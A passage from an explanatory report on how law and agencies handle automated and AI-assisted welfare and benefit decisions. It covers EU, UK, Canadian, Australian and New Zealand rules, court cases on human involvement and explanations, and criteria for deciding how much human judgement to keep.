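An agency can do that without waiting for a court by automatically reopening similar cases whenever an appeal exposes a fault. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals in the earlier example happened because the software counted relatives' money as income, and the other 800 had unrelated causes. About 36 of the 60 successful appeals would involve this fault. If the agency reopened every refusal based on a deposit and asked each person what the money was for, it could correct all 1,200, provided everyone replied. Together with the other 24 successful appeals, this would leave 776 errors,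 compared with 1,940 with appeals alone.

To find others affected by the same error, the agency must keep a record of which condition led to each refusal. That is easy with a rule-based system but harder with a predictive model, where many facts contribute to a score. The agency could still correct the faulty data and run the model again for everyone. A language model could help by reading all the appeal letters and grouping similar complaints, or by searching old files for the same problem. Staff would need to check some of the files the model did not flag, because the people in those files would never know about the search.

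Reopening decisions could also make people afraid of losing what they already have, so the agency should promise to do it only to correct decisions in their favour. The agency also needs an official who must check, after each successful appeal, whether the software has made the same mistake in other cases. Robodebt's officials ignored many tribunal decisions, so a legislature may need to make this check a legal duty with a deadline.

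## What the law requires of human involvement

Legislatures have paid more attention to what happens before a decision is issued, especially whether a person must take part in making it. Some ban fully automated decisions, with listed exceptions. Others allow them but let the affected person ask for human involvement afterwards. A law can also require developers to build software that people can oversee, impose heavier duties where a decision could do more harm, or simply authorise a computer to decide.

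Most of these laws need a way to tell whether a person really took part in a decision. At a hypothetical benefits agency, a predictive model recommends granting or refusing each claim. The computer issues the grants, and a clerk, Leah, approves the refusals. She handles about 200 a day, which gives her two and a quarter minutes for each in a working day of seven and a half hours. She may reject a recommendation, but last month she did so only 3 times in 4,000. Whether the law treats Leah or the model as having made those decisions depends on where she works.

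### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. The EU's data protection authorities read the article as a ban that protects people whether or not they object, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that reading in 2023.

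Article 22 makes three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need a law, because an applicant with no other income can hardly refuse consent. For contracts and consent, Article 22 guarantees the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable" safeguards, though the Court has treated the same rights as the minimum for those decisions too.

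How much the ban protects claimants therefore depends largely on what national parliaments authorise. Germany's general law on administrative procedure lets a computer issue a decision by itself only if another law permits it and officials have no discretion. Its law on social benefits is looser and allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case individually. Either law would let software check Mrs Hall's age. The general law would not let it decide what care was "reasonable and necessary", and under the benefits law somebody would have to decide whether her fear of the bath was reason enough to involve an official.

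Article 22 doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. Robodebt's averaging would have come under it just as a language model would.

### What makes involvement meaningful

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 largely prevent agencies from avoiding the rules on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

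In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had cut off several drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not convinced that the employees' involvement had been much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown their qualifications and knowledge.

The test covers the conditions in which people review cases, not whether their review improves decisions. A reviewer can have the authority, the training and the whole file and still make decisions worse, as most of the American bail judges did when they overrode the algorithm.

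### A score that others rely on

SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, gave a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been worked out, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in people's protection, because the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it if its argument had succeeded.

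After this ruling, an agency can't easily avoid Article 22 by adding a clerk who nearly always follows the score. A company that calculates scores for an agency may also be making the decisions itself. But the case was about loans and a score that one business supplied to another, and the Court did not say exactly how much reliance on a score is too much.

Fraud scores are a harder case, because their immediate result is an investigation. In Amsterdam's pilot, every application above the threshold went to investigators, so the city relied heavily on the score. A court would also have to find that an investigation affects someone as significantly as a legal decision does. That is easier to argue if the agency stops payments as soon as the model flags a claim than if an official only rereads the file.

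### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know why. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but lawyers had argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own result.

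The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach that result. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must show that part to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

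Under this ruling, Mrs Hall should be able to learn that the formula deducted two hours because her daughter visits. She would still need a way to appeal the deduction.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the digital omnibus. The new text would begin with the cases in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, rather than with a person's right to avoid them. It would also make clear that a company can automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. The change would matter less for welfare, because agencies could still rely on laws that authorise automation. The proposal is separate from the omnibus on AI that became law in July 2026. Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to change it.

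### A warning for the judge

An American court was more tolerant of secret methods. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge, who had seen a COMPAS report rating him high risk, sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't test the score's accuracy because its developer wouldn't disclose how it was calculated, and that a prediction based on group data denied him an individual sentence.

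In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score and that the judge was free to disagree with the result. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also see a written warning about the score, including that the developer keeps the weights secret and that nobody had yet validated the score on people in Wisconsin.

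This safeguard is easy to adopt because it changes only what the judge reads. But a judge who knows that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know whether it is wrong about the defendant in front of her. Being able to check the inputs helps a defendant if the software has confused his records with someone else's, but not if he thinks the formula gives too much weight to his age.

### The duty to design for oversight

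The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes AI as "high-risk" if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence the outcome are exempt, unless they profile people. The supplier of a note-taking tool might claim this exemption, but the claim might fail, because a summary that leaves out Mrs Hall's trouble with the bath could materially influence her care hours.

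Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 applies to whoever uses the system, so an agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

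Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. An agency could comply by having a trained team monitor the system and intervene when needed, if that suited the risk. Even a well-designed override does not help if staff have no time to use it, so the duties in Article 26 matter as much as the system's design.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a person made on the basis of the system's output, so an agency can't avoid giving an explanation by showing that the human involvement was real. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

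Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to benefit systems from August 2026, but the omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Commission had argued that the technical standards developers needed were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it may be of little practical use before then. Under the Act as passed in 2024, public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

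The Act has a large gap for welfare. It defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt and many of the systems that have done the most harm to claimants would probably fall outside this definition, although it could cover a far less dangerous language model.

### Permission first, a human on request

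Britain copied Article 22 into its own law when it left the EU, and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions by solely automated means for any lawful purpose, provided they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The government thought the old rules were unclear and discouraged organisations from using automation responsibly. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

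The old restriction still applies to sensitive data, including health data. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law provides for the decision and there is a substantial public interest. Mrs Hall's care assessment contains a lot of health data, so she keeps more protection than a man whose claim depends only on his wages.

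The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could raise or lower the standard without a new Act.

A right to human intervention on request, like a right to appeal, protects only people who ask for it. The European ban also protects people who don't ask, but it prevents some automated decisions that would have been correct and quick.

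### Duties that rise with the impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to answer a long questionnaire about each system before they use it. The directive covers software that assists officials or replaces them, whether it uses AI or simple rules. The answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four levels, ranging from Level I, for decisions that have little effect and are easily reversed, to Level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects.

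At Levels I and II, the system may decide by itself. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision. Requirements such as outside review and explanation are also stricter at higher levels.

This matches the effort to the stakes better than a single rule for every decision, but the result depends heavily on the questionnaire, which also awards points for precautions such as consultation and testing. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points can deduct 15 per cent from its impact score. Level III begins just above 50 per cent, so a system that scored 55 per cent could drop to Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. Good testing is a reason to trust a system more, but a wrong decision is still just as hard to reverse.

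The Directive is a government policy, not a statute, so it gives applicants no clear right to sue a department that breaks it. It also covers only federal bodies. Canada's provinces run most social assistance and home care, so the Directive would probably not help Mrs Hall.

### Australia's law on evaluative determinations

Some laws expressly let a computer decide. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Australia had 46 such provisions by 2024, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a University of Technology Sydney submission to a Senate committee.

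Australian agencies have a particular reason to want such provisions. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his debt. Two of three federal judges held that the letter was not a legal decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. If that reasoning applies to benefits granted by a computer, they may not be valid unless a statute says they are.

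In August 2026 Australia's parliament passed a law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). The law lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for a computer to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is valid. The law's term for these is "evaluative determinations". Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that had expressly allowed computers to make discretionary decisions.

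The power to automate decisions is narrow. The Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive must first write an instrument listing the circumstances in which the answer must always be the same. For example, the answer might always be yes if circumstance A is present and always no if E is present. A person decides any case the instrument doesn't cover. The circumstances must be objective enough for a computer to establish, as when someone claims a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits their existing plan. A rule-based system can handle such a claim, because the real judgement is exercised when the chief executive writes the instrument.

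The limit could move as software improves. A language model may soon be able to determine reliably whether a doctor's letter describes a lasting condition. The chief executive would then decide whether that assessment was objective enough to add to an instrument.

At first, the law lists only the provisions on grouping the support in a plan and on claims and payments. The government's main reason for automation is that the agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, which its staff could not process by hand. The agency is also considering automatic checks of applicants' age and residence. The law does not yet list the provisions for setting budgets under a new kind of plan, due to start in April 2027, because officials had not decided what part computers would play. The minister can add provisions by an instrument that parliament can strike down.

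The agency must publish a draft of each instrument seven days before the chief executive makes it. Where the law already requires notice of a decision, the notice must say that a computer made the decision. Existing rights of review remain, and the chief executive can replace a wrong result and backdate the correction. But a decision stays valid even if the agency forgot to tell the person about the computer or failed to take reasonable steps to check the system. The department says thousands of decisions a day would otherwise be in doubt. The Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's last changes, none of which affected automation.

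Brennan and colleagues objected to the bill as the government introduced it because only the chief executive, acting personally, could replace a computer's result. Staff who knew the disabled person could not do it, and nobody could compel the chief executive to consider a request. Brennan and colleagues would let a computer exercise discretion only where this clearly benefits the affected person. That rule would prevent wrongful automated refusals but still allow mistaken grants, so it suits decisions where a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a mistaken grant.

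They were also worried about a new assessment tool for NDIS plans. As announced in 2025, staff would interview the disabled person but could not change the budget the tool produced, only ask for another assessment with different information. This resembles the aged-care system, where the Senate has voted to restore the override.

### New Zealand's general power

New Zealand has gone further in one respect. Its new law lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to make "any decision" under any provisions it specifies, whereas the old law allowed only particular uses. The government passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill on 29 May 2026 under urgency, which skipped the committee stage where the public can comment. The bill received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026),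 and came into force on 1 July, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*.

Louise Upston, the minister responsible, said the law would help the system deliver support efficiently, consistently and sustainably (National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026)). The Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) adds that automation will reduce the burden on frontline staff and improve accuracy. The ministry expects this law and an earlier one to save a combined $158 million over five years. The only part of the new law it expects to save money, about $20.5 million, is a change to what happens when a claimant's child turns 18.

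Under the planned changes, the computer would continue a claimant's benefit if she confirms at a yearly review that her details are correct, and suspend it if she doesn't reply in time. Staff must first look at some cases, such as those of people who have reported no changes for three years. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that the ministry told the public broadcaster RNZ the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT.

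Even a simple rule can cause serious harm. Suppose Mrs Hall spends a month in hospital and doesn't see the letter. The computer records only that she hasn't replied. The ministry aims to give claimants at least 20 working days' notice, and generally cancels a benefit after eight weeks without a reply. A clerk might have telephoned her before suspending the payment, though a busy one might have suspended it just as quickly.

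The Ministry of Social Development told RNZ (2025) that it did not use automated decisions for sanctions and had no plans to. A claimant suspended for not answering a review loses her money even if the ministry does not count the suspension as a sanction. In the bill's disclosure statement, the ministry accepts that people may lose income, yet answers "no" when asked whether the bill creates or changes a power to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests.

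Under the law, the ministry must have a standard for automated decisions and consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commissioner on it. The standard requires substantial human involvement if officials can't remove or sufficiently reduce a system's unintended bias. The Privacy Commissioner supported the safeguards but remained concerned about how general the power was. The Green Party (2026) opposed the bill, arguing that a computer can't see the circumstances of someone in poverty or judge whether the rules fit them.

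### Rules for automation across government

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that Australia consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024, but Brennan and colleagues complained in May 2026 that nothing had followed. The government has since promised rules, and the Attorney-General will lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

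Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on automated decision-making on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a site that tracks parliament, the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). Agencies would have to assess the risks first, explain decisions to the people affected and make sure that a person could override high-risk systems. There would be a public register of systems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could audit them.

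The bill combines several of the foreign techniques and would apply to automation authorised under other laws, possibly including the NDIS law. It had reached its second reading when OPAX recorded its progress, but as a private member's bill it has little chance of passing without government support.

### Leah's 200 refusals

The outcome of Leah's case would differ under these laws. The table is for a case in which she sees a summary of each claim and would need ten minutes to read the full file.

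| Law | Main question | Leah's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Does she have the authority and competence to change the result, and does she consider all the relevant data? | Probably solely automated, and so banned unless a law authorises them |
| SCHUFA judgment | Does she draw strongly on the model? | Almost certainly, so the recommendation itself may be the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Is her involvement meaningful? | Probably not, but the agency may still automate if it provides safeguards and meets the stricter rules for health data |
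| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Can she oversee the system, and has the agency equipped her to do it? | She needs training, authority and support, but the Act sets no minimum time per case |
| Canada's directive | How serious and reversible is the decision? | The agency needs her only at Levels III and IV |
| Australia's NDIS law | Did the computer decide, or only assist? | If it only assisted, the new safeguards don't apply |
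| New Zealand's Act | Is her involvement substantial? | If it isn't, the ministry must approve the system and apply its safeguards |

In Australia, involving a person who adds almost nothing to a decision could leave claimants with less protection than involving no person at all. The Australian Department of Health explains that an agency generally needs no special authority to use a computer that only helps an official decide. The agency could therefore keep Leah, call the model's output a recommendation, and avoid having to tell people that a computer was involved. If it removed her, it would have to publish its rules and mention the computer in its notices. A claimant could still argue in court that Leah never really made a decision, but he would first have to find out how she works.

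Suppose the agency hires four more clerks, so that each handles 40 refusals a day. Leah now has just over 11 minutes per refusal, enough to read the file but hardly enough to phone anyone. If she also has the training and the power to change the result, her involvement is probably meaningful under the GDPR and the UK Act.

SCHUFA could still cause difficulty for the agency. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 refusals, a perfect reviewer would change only 4 in 4,000, hardly more than Leah changed when she had no time to read. A court that looked only at how often she agreed with the model couldn't tell careful work from rubber-stamping. It would need to know which documents she opened, how long she spent on them and why she agreed. The GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply, so an agency that wants to rely on Leah's judgement should record all three.

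## Deciding how much judgement to keep, decision by decision

Most of the laws that could apply to Leah treat very different decisions alike. Canada's directive sets stricter duties for decisions with more impact, but it also matters how easily a mistake can be corrected. A mistake in a pension increase can affect a million people and still be easy to correct, while a social worker's mistake in leaving a child at home affects one family and may be impossible to undo.

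An authority can compare its decisions by asking six questions about each:

- How much harm would a wrong decision do, and could anyone undo it?
- How soon does the person need an answer?
- Does the rule call for judgement, or only for facts and arithmetic?
- Would anybody notice a mistake?
- Could the affected person realistically challenge the result?
- Would a reviewer know anything useful that the system doesn't?

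A reviewer who has only the system's summary may introduce more errors than she corrects, so the authority should either have her meet the applicant or assign her other work.

Green bases the choice on how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs little discretion and tests show the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can make most or all of the decision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the authority should add the algorithm only if research shows it improves their decisions. The standard rises with the stakes, so an error rate acceptable for a cooker grant may be far too high for a custody decision.

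Green wrote in 2022 about algorithms that follow predetermined rules. A language model can apply "reasonable and necessary" to details that nobody listed in advance, so the need for discretion is a weaker reason to exclude it than to exclude those algorithms. But Green also wants access to an algorithm's source code and training data, which the companies selling the leading language models rarely give. A language model could therefore do well in tests and still not meet his standard.

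### Where the criteria conflict

The decisions that could do the most harm are often urgent too. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes more human involvement where the risk is higher, but acknowledges that human review can delay urgent decisions. For Mrs Hall, an authority can avoid some of this delay by splitting the decision in two. Software could immediately grant her six hours of care, and a social worker could visit within a fortnight to settle the final figure.

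High stakes are a reason both to keep a person making the decision and to use whichever method makes fewer mistakes. If a judge would wrongly jail 80 of 1,000 defendants and a model only 50, keeping the judge means wrongly jailing 30 more people.

People agree least about the right answer in decisions that need the most judgement. In these cases, an authority can't easily show that either the AI system or the caseworker is good enough. The caseworker has the better claim to decide if she has met the applicant and can respond to objections.

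Adding up points for the six questions would hide these conflicts. An irreversible decision might get a low total because it is easy to appeal.

### Five decisions compared

| | Raising a pension | Checking income at renewal | Setting a home-care level | Choosing claims to investigate | Removing a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | Usually small and repayable | Serious if payments stop | Serious, and missed care is lost | False suspicion, sometimes lost payments | Extreme either way |
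| Urgency | Low | High if money is about to stop | Often high | Usually low | Sometimes a matter of hours |
| Judgement | None once the rate is set | Little, except for unusual income | A lot | Some | A great deal |
| Finding errors | Easy, by recalculating | Fairly easy, from payslips | Hard, with no agreed answer | Missed cases need random checks | Seldom certain |
| Chance to contest | Good, if people notice | Good, with time and records | Poor for someone ill | Poor if nobody gives a reason | In court, perhaps after the removal |
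| What a reviewer can add | Almost nothing in single cases | Facts from the claimant or employer | What she saw and heard in the home | Little, unless she looks beyond the file | Visits, interviews and other professionals' views |

Many governments raise pensions every year in line with prices or wages. Ministers or parliament should choose the measure, and software can calculate and apply the increase. Suppose the increase is 3 per cent but a programmer enters 0.3. A pension of £200 a week then rises to £200.60 instead of £206, and a million people on that pension lose a total of £5.4 million a week. A clerk who approved each payment separately would probably miss this, but an official who worked out a few pensions by hand would see it at once. She should test at least one pension of each type, and she needs the power to stop the payments and correct every affected pension without waiting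 for complaints.

At a benefit renewal, software can collect a claimant's wages and recalculate her award. If the result is the same or higher, it can renew the benefit without a caseworker. If the result is lower, the data may cover the wrong period, or a deposit may be money for a relative's medicine rather than income. A language model could ask about the difference and accept an explanation in the claimant's favour, but a person should decide whether to reduce or stop her payments. That person must be able to ring the employer, accept evidence other than payslips and keep paying her in the meantime, because otherwise the review would only repeat the software's comparison.

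For home care, a language model can write up the visit and a formula can suggest the hours. The social worker who saw Mrs Hall's bathroom should correct the notes, write down her own figure before she sees the formula's, and set the award. She needs to be able to go above or below the formula's figure if she gives reasons. Her managers can control spending by comparing her awards with her colleagues'. The case for letting her decide would be weaker if a trial showed that people did just as well when software set their hours and anyone who objected could see a social worker.

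Software can also choose which claims to investigate, provided the agency picks some at random to find what the model misses. Kandikatla and Radeljić think general monitoring, without human approval of each case, suits financial fraud detection because it doesn't slow the work. But a bank that blocks a card can often ring the customer within minutes, while a benefits office that stops a payment may leave someone without money for food. If payments continue during the investigation, an official could check the reasons for a monthly sample of flags. If payments would stop at once, the official should first check the reasons for every flag and be able to drop the case.

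The investigator should be someone else, who hasn't seen the score. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), also worries about officers treating a flag as proof. Its *Question Period Note* describes a two-step human process for one of its tools, intended partly to stop officers from refusing an application simply because a system flagged it.

When social workers consider removing a child, software can gather the family's records and help decide which reports to look at first, as it does in Colorado. A social worker must decide whether the child is in danger, after visiting the home and reading the original records. She needs that information to notice when the software's risk score is wrong, as workers did in a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues. She must be free to remove the child despite a low score or leave the child at home despite a high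 one. In an emergency she may have to remove the child before a court hearing, so a court must hear the family soon afterwards and be able to send the child home.

### Software that may grant but not refuse

One simple rule is that software may approve requests, but only a person may refuse them. IRCC follows this rule for visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that a tool approves the eligibility of the most routine applicants, using rules that officers wrote and others that machine learning found in past files. All other applications go to an officer, who approves most of them. The tool never refuses an application or recommends refusal. An officer does the security checks for every applicant, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's approval.

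Finnish Customs uses a similar rule when people ask it to review a decision. A computer may grant the request, but an official must issue any "adverse or deviating" decision. If Mrs Hall asks for ten hours and gets six, the simple version of the rule leaves unclear whether the software has granted her request or refused it. Under the Finnish rule, a person would have to make that decision because it deviates from what she asked for.

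Other Finnish authorities automate refusals too. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* says people can ask for a review of an automated negative decision. The centre tells people when a computer has made the decision, and a person handles cases that don't meet its conditions for automation.

The rule against automatic refusals makes good use of staff time where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful grant. *Humble Machines* (2022) argues that agencies should count the costs of misplaced distrust when they set a system's thresholds. It gives the example of an automated email that ended someone's welfare for "failure to cooperate". If the rule also covered debts and lost payments, an official would have had to decide that each person owed money before Robodebt could send them a notice.

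The main cost is wrongful payments. Suppose software grants 7,000 claims a year, 2 per cent of them wrongly, and each mistake costs £1,500. The agency loses £210,000. Having staff check every grant, at £15 each, would cost £105,000. If they caught 40 per cent of the mistakes, they would save only £84,000, even if they never overturned a correct grant. The checks would break even at an error rate of 2.5 per cent, so the agency needs to check a random sample of grants to estimate its error rate.

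Dishonest applicants may also learn what the software accepts, which is why IRCC keeps its rules secret. A mistaken grant can harm an honest claimant if the agency later demands the money back. An agency that lets a computer grant claims should normally bear the cost of its own mistakes.

The rule doesn't work for decisions about removing a child from home, because leaving the child there isn't necessarily the safe or generous choice. Wrongly removing a child or wrongly leaving one at home can ruin a life, so a person should make the decision whether the child is removed or stays.

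### People left in the queue

Software that never refuses anyone can still leave eligible people without help while they wait for an official. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 applications a week, and its software grants 700 immediately. The other 300 need an official, but the officials can decide only 250 a week. The queue grows by 50 people a week and reaches 2,600 after a year, when a new applicant will wait more than ten weeks. If half the people in the queue qualify, 1,300 eligible people are going without help.

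Some groups also wait longer than others. IRCC bases some of its rules on officers' past decisions and checks that the tool's results match those of a full human review. If officers used to be suspicious of one group, the tool may send more people from that group to the queue. Norway's child benefit system already makes foreign workers' families wait longer, without any machine learning.

New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people who wait months for a visa often can't tell whether automated sorting affected their case. The article describes *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), which compared the Canadian government's impact assessment of its visa sorting system with thousands of posts on immigration forums. Such posts can show what confuses applicants, but not how often the software causes a delay.

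When money is short, a low ranking can amount to a refusal. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that "may not reject anyone on its own" but ranks households for a person to review, within a fixed budget. If the budget covers only 600 of 1,000 households, the other 400 get nothing, even if nobody rejects them. Nowak has trained the model only on synthetic data. The paper also cites an aid programme in Togo that ranked households by their phone records and, in a rural evaluation, missed 53 per cent of the people it was meant to reach.

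An agency that adopts the rule should therefore set a deadline for human decisions. Otherwise it could save money by employing too few officials and leaving applicants waiting instead of refusing them. If it misses the deadline, it could pay a benefit provisionally, though this wouldn't help someone who needs a place in a care home that is full. It should tell applicants when they are waiting for an official's decision, and publish how long they wait compared with applicants whom the software approves. Software could also move the most urgent cases to the front of the queue.

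### Making the authority prove its case

Green would first ask whether the authority should have the system at all. In his proposal for institutional oversight, the authority must justify the system in writing, and a democratic body or the public must then approve it.

Green would ban uses so unjust that no improvement in accuracy could make them acceptable. To justify any other use, the authority must show that the decision suits an algorithm and that the algorithm is reliable enough. If it plans to have people check the results, it must also prove that they can. Green suggests testing this arrangement first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use it. The authority should adopt the system only if the tests suggest that it will improve decisions. It must then keep monitoring how staff use it, for example by comparing their overrides for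 different racial groups.

Approval could work as it does in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, city departments there have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology. They publish a report on what the technology would do, and councillors discuss it at an open meeting before the council decides. For national agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and has to respond to them. This procedure is weaker because the agency makes the final decision, though courts can review it.

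Green's proposal makes it harder for leaders to blame junior staff. Green describes how Detroit's police chief blamed poor work by investigators after facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The proposal would have required him to defend that figure in public before anyone used the system.

However, the burden of proof falls on the new system, not the existing one. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 6 per cent of 10,000 applicants a year and software would wrongly refuse 3 per cent. Each year spent on testing and debate would then lead to 300 more wrongful refusals than using the software. Green points out that an authority can reject an algorithm and make other changes instead. It should still have to publish the error rate of its human process, so that the public can compare it with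 the software's.

### Authorities with little money or expertise

A small council may have too few cases to produce the evidence. Suppose it makes 400 care assessments a year and wants to know whether human review cuts its error rate from 10 per cent to 7. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 1,350 cases with review and 1,350 without, which would take almost seven years. Twenty councils of that size could pool their cases and finish in about four months. Each would still need a smaller test with its own staff because, as Green notes, people's response to an algorithm depends on local arrangements.

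Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on American public benefits, point out that agencies often buy AI to work more efficiently, yet proper oversight takes staff, time and money. An agency that adopts software because it has too few caseworkers may therefore be the least able to supervise it. Supervision is part of the cost of the software, so an agency that can't pay for both can't afford the software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also find that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight work best for benefits. A national body could pay for tests of this and publish the results, as long as it doesn't also sell the software.

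Public review also depends on information, because people can hardly reject a system they know almost nothing about. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* reports that in September 2025 the Public Law Project's register listed nine automated tools in British welfare administration, six of them with a low transparency rating.

Publishing more information isn't always enough. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's register of algorithms, focusing on a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. Such registers often contain too little information to be useful, or are too technical for most citizens. In workshops, eight people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups identified dangers that the register alone didn't reveal, such as claimants being unable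 to contest a wrong decision. Eight people are too few to represent the city, but even a poor council could afford to consult a well-informed group of that size about possible harms.

Approval by elected politicians is no guarantee either, since Australia's government adopted Robodebt as a budget measure. Most voters don't receive the benefits in question and may accept risks that recipients wouldn't.

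### What benefit recipients think

Surveys of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain suggest that recipients see these risks differently (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*).

In the first survey, 987 Americans compared a public servant, who would take eight weeks to decide a benefit claim, with an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but wrongly refuse more people. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, people answering for themselves would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals to save one week. In the second survey, of 1,462 British people, the figure was about 5 points.

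In both countries, people receiving benefits were less willing than others to let AI decide, by just under 6 points on the 100-point scale. When asked to answer as a claimant would, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the American survey and 4.2 in the British one, where they earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. Having claimed benefits in the past, or knowing somebody who had, made no detectable difference. British claimants estimated non-claimants' willingness roughly correctly.

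The third survey asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared almost as much as non-claimants about accuracy but only about half as much about speed, even though claimants are the ones who have to wait. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

Half of the British participants learned that they could appeal to a public servant. Most understood this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their choices. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research, says that the right of appeal slightly increased trust. Either way, an authority can't expect people to accept a system just because they can appeal.

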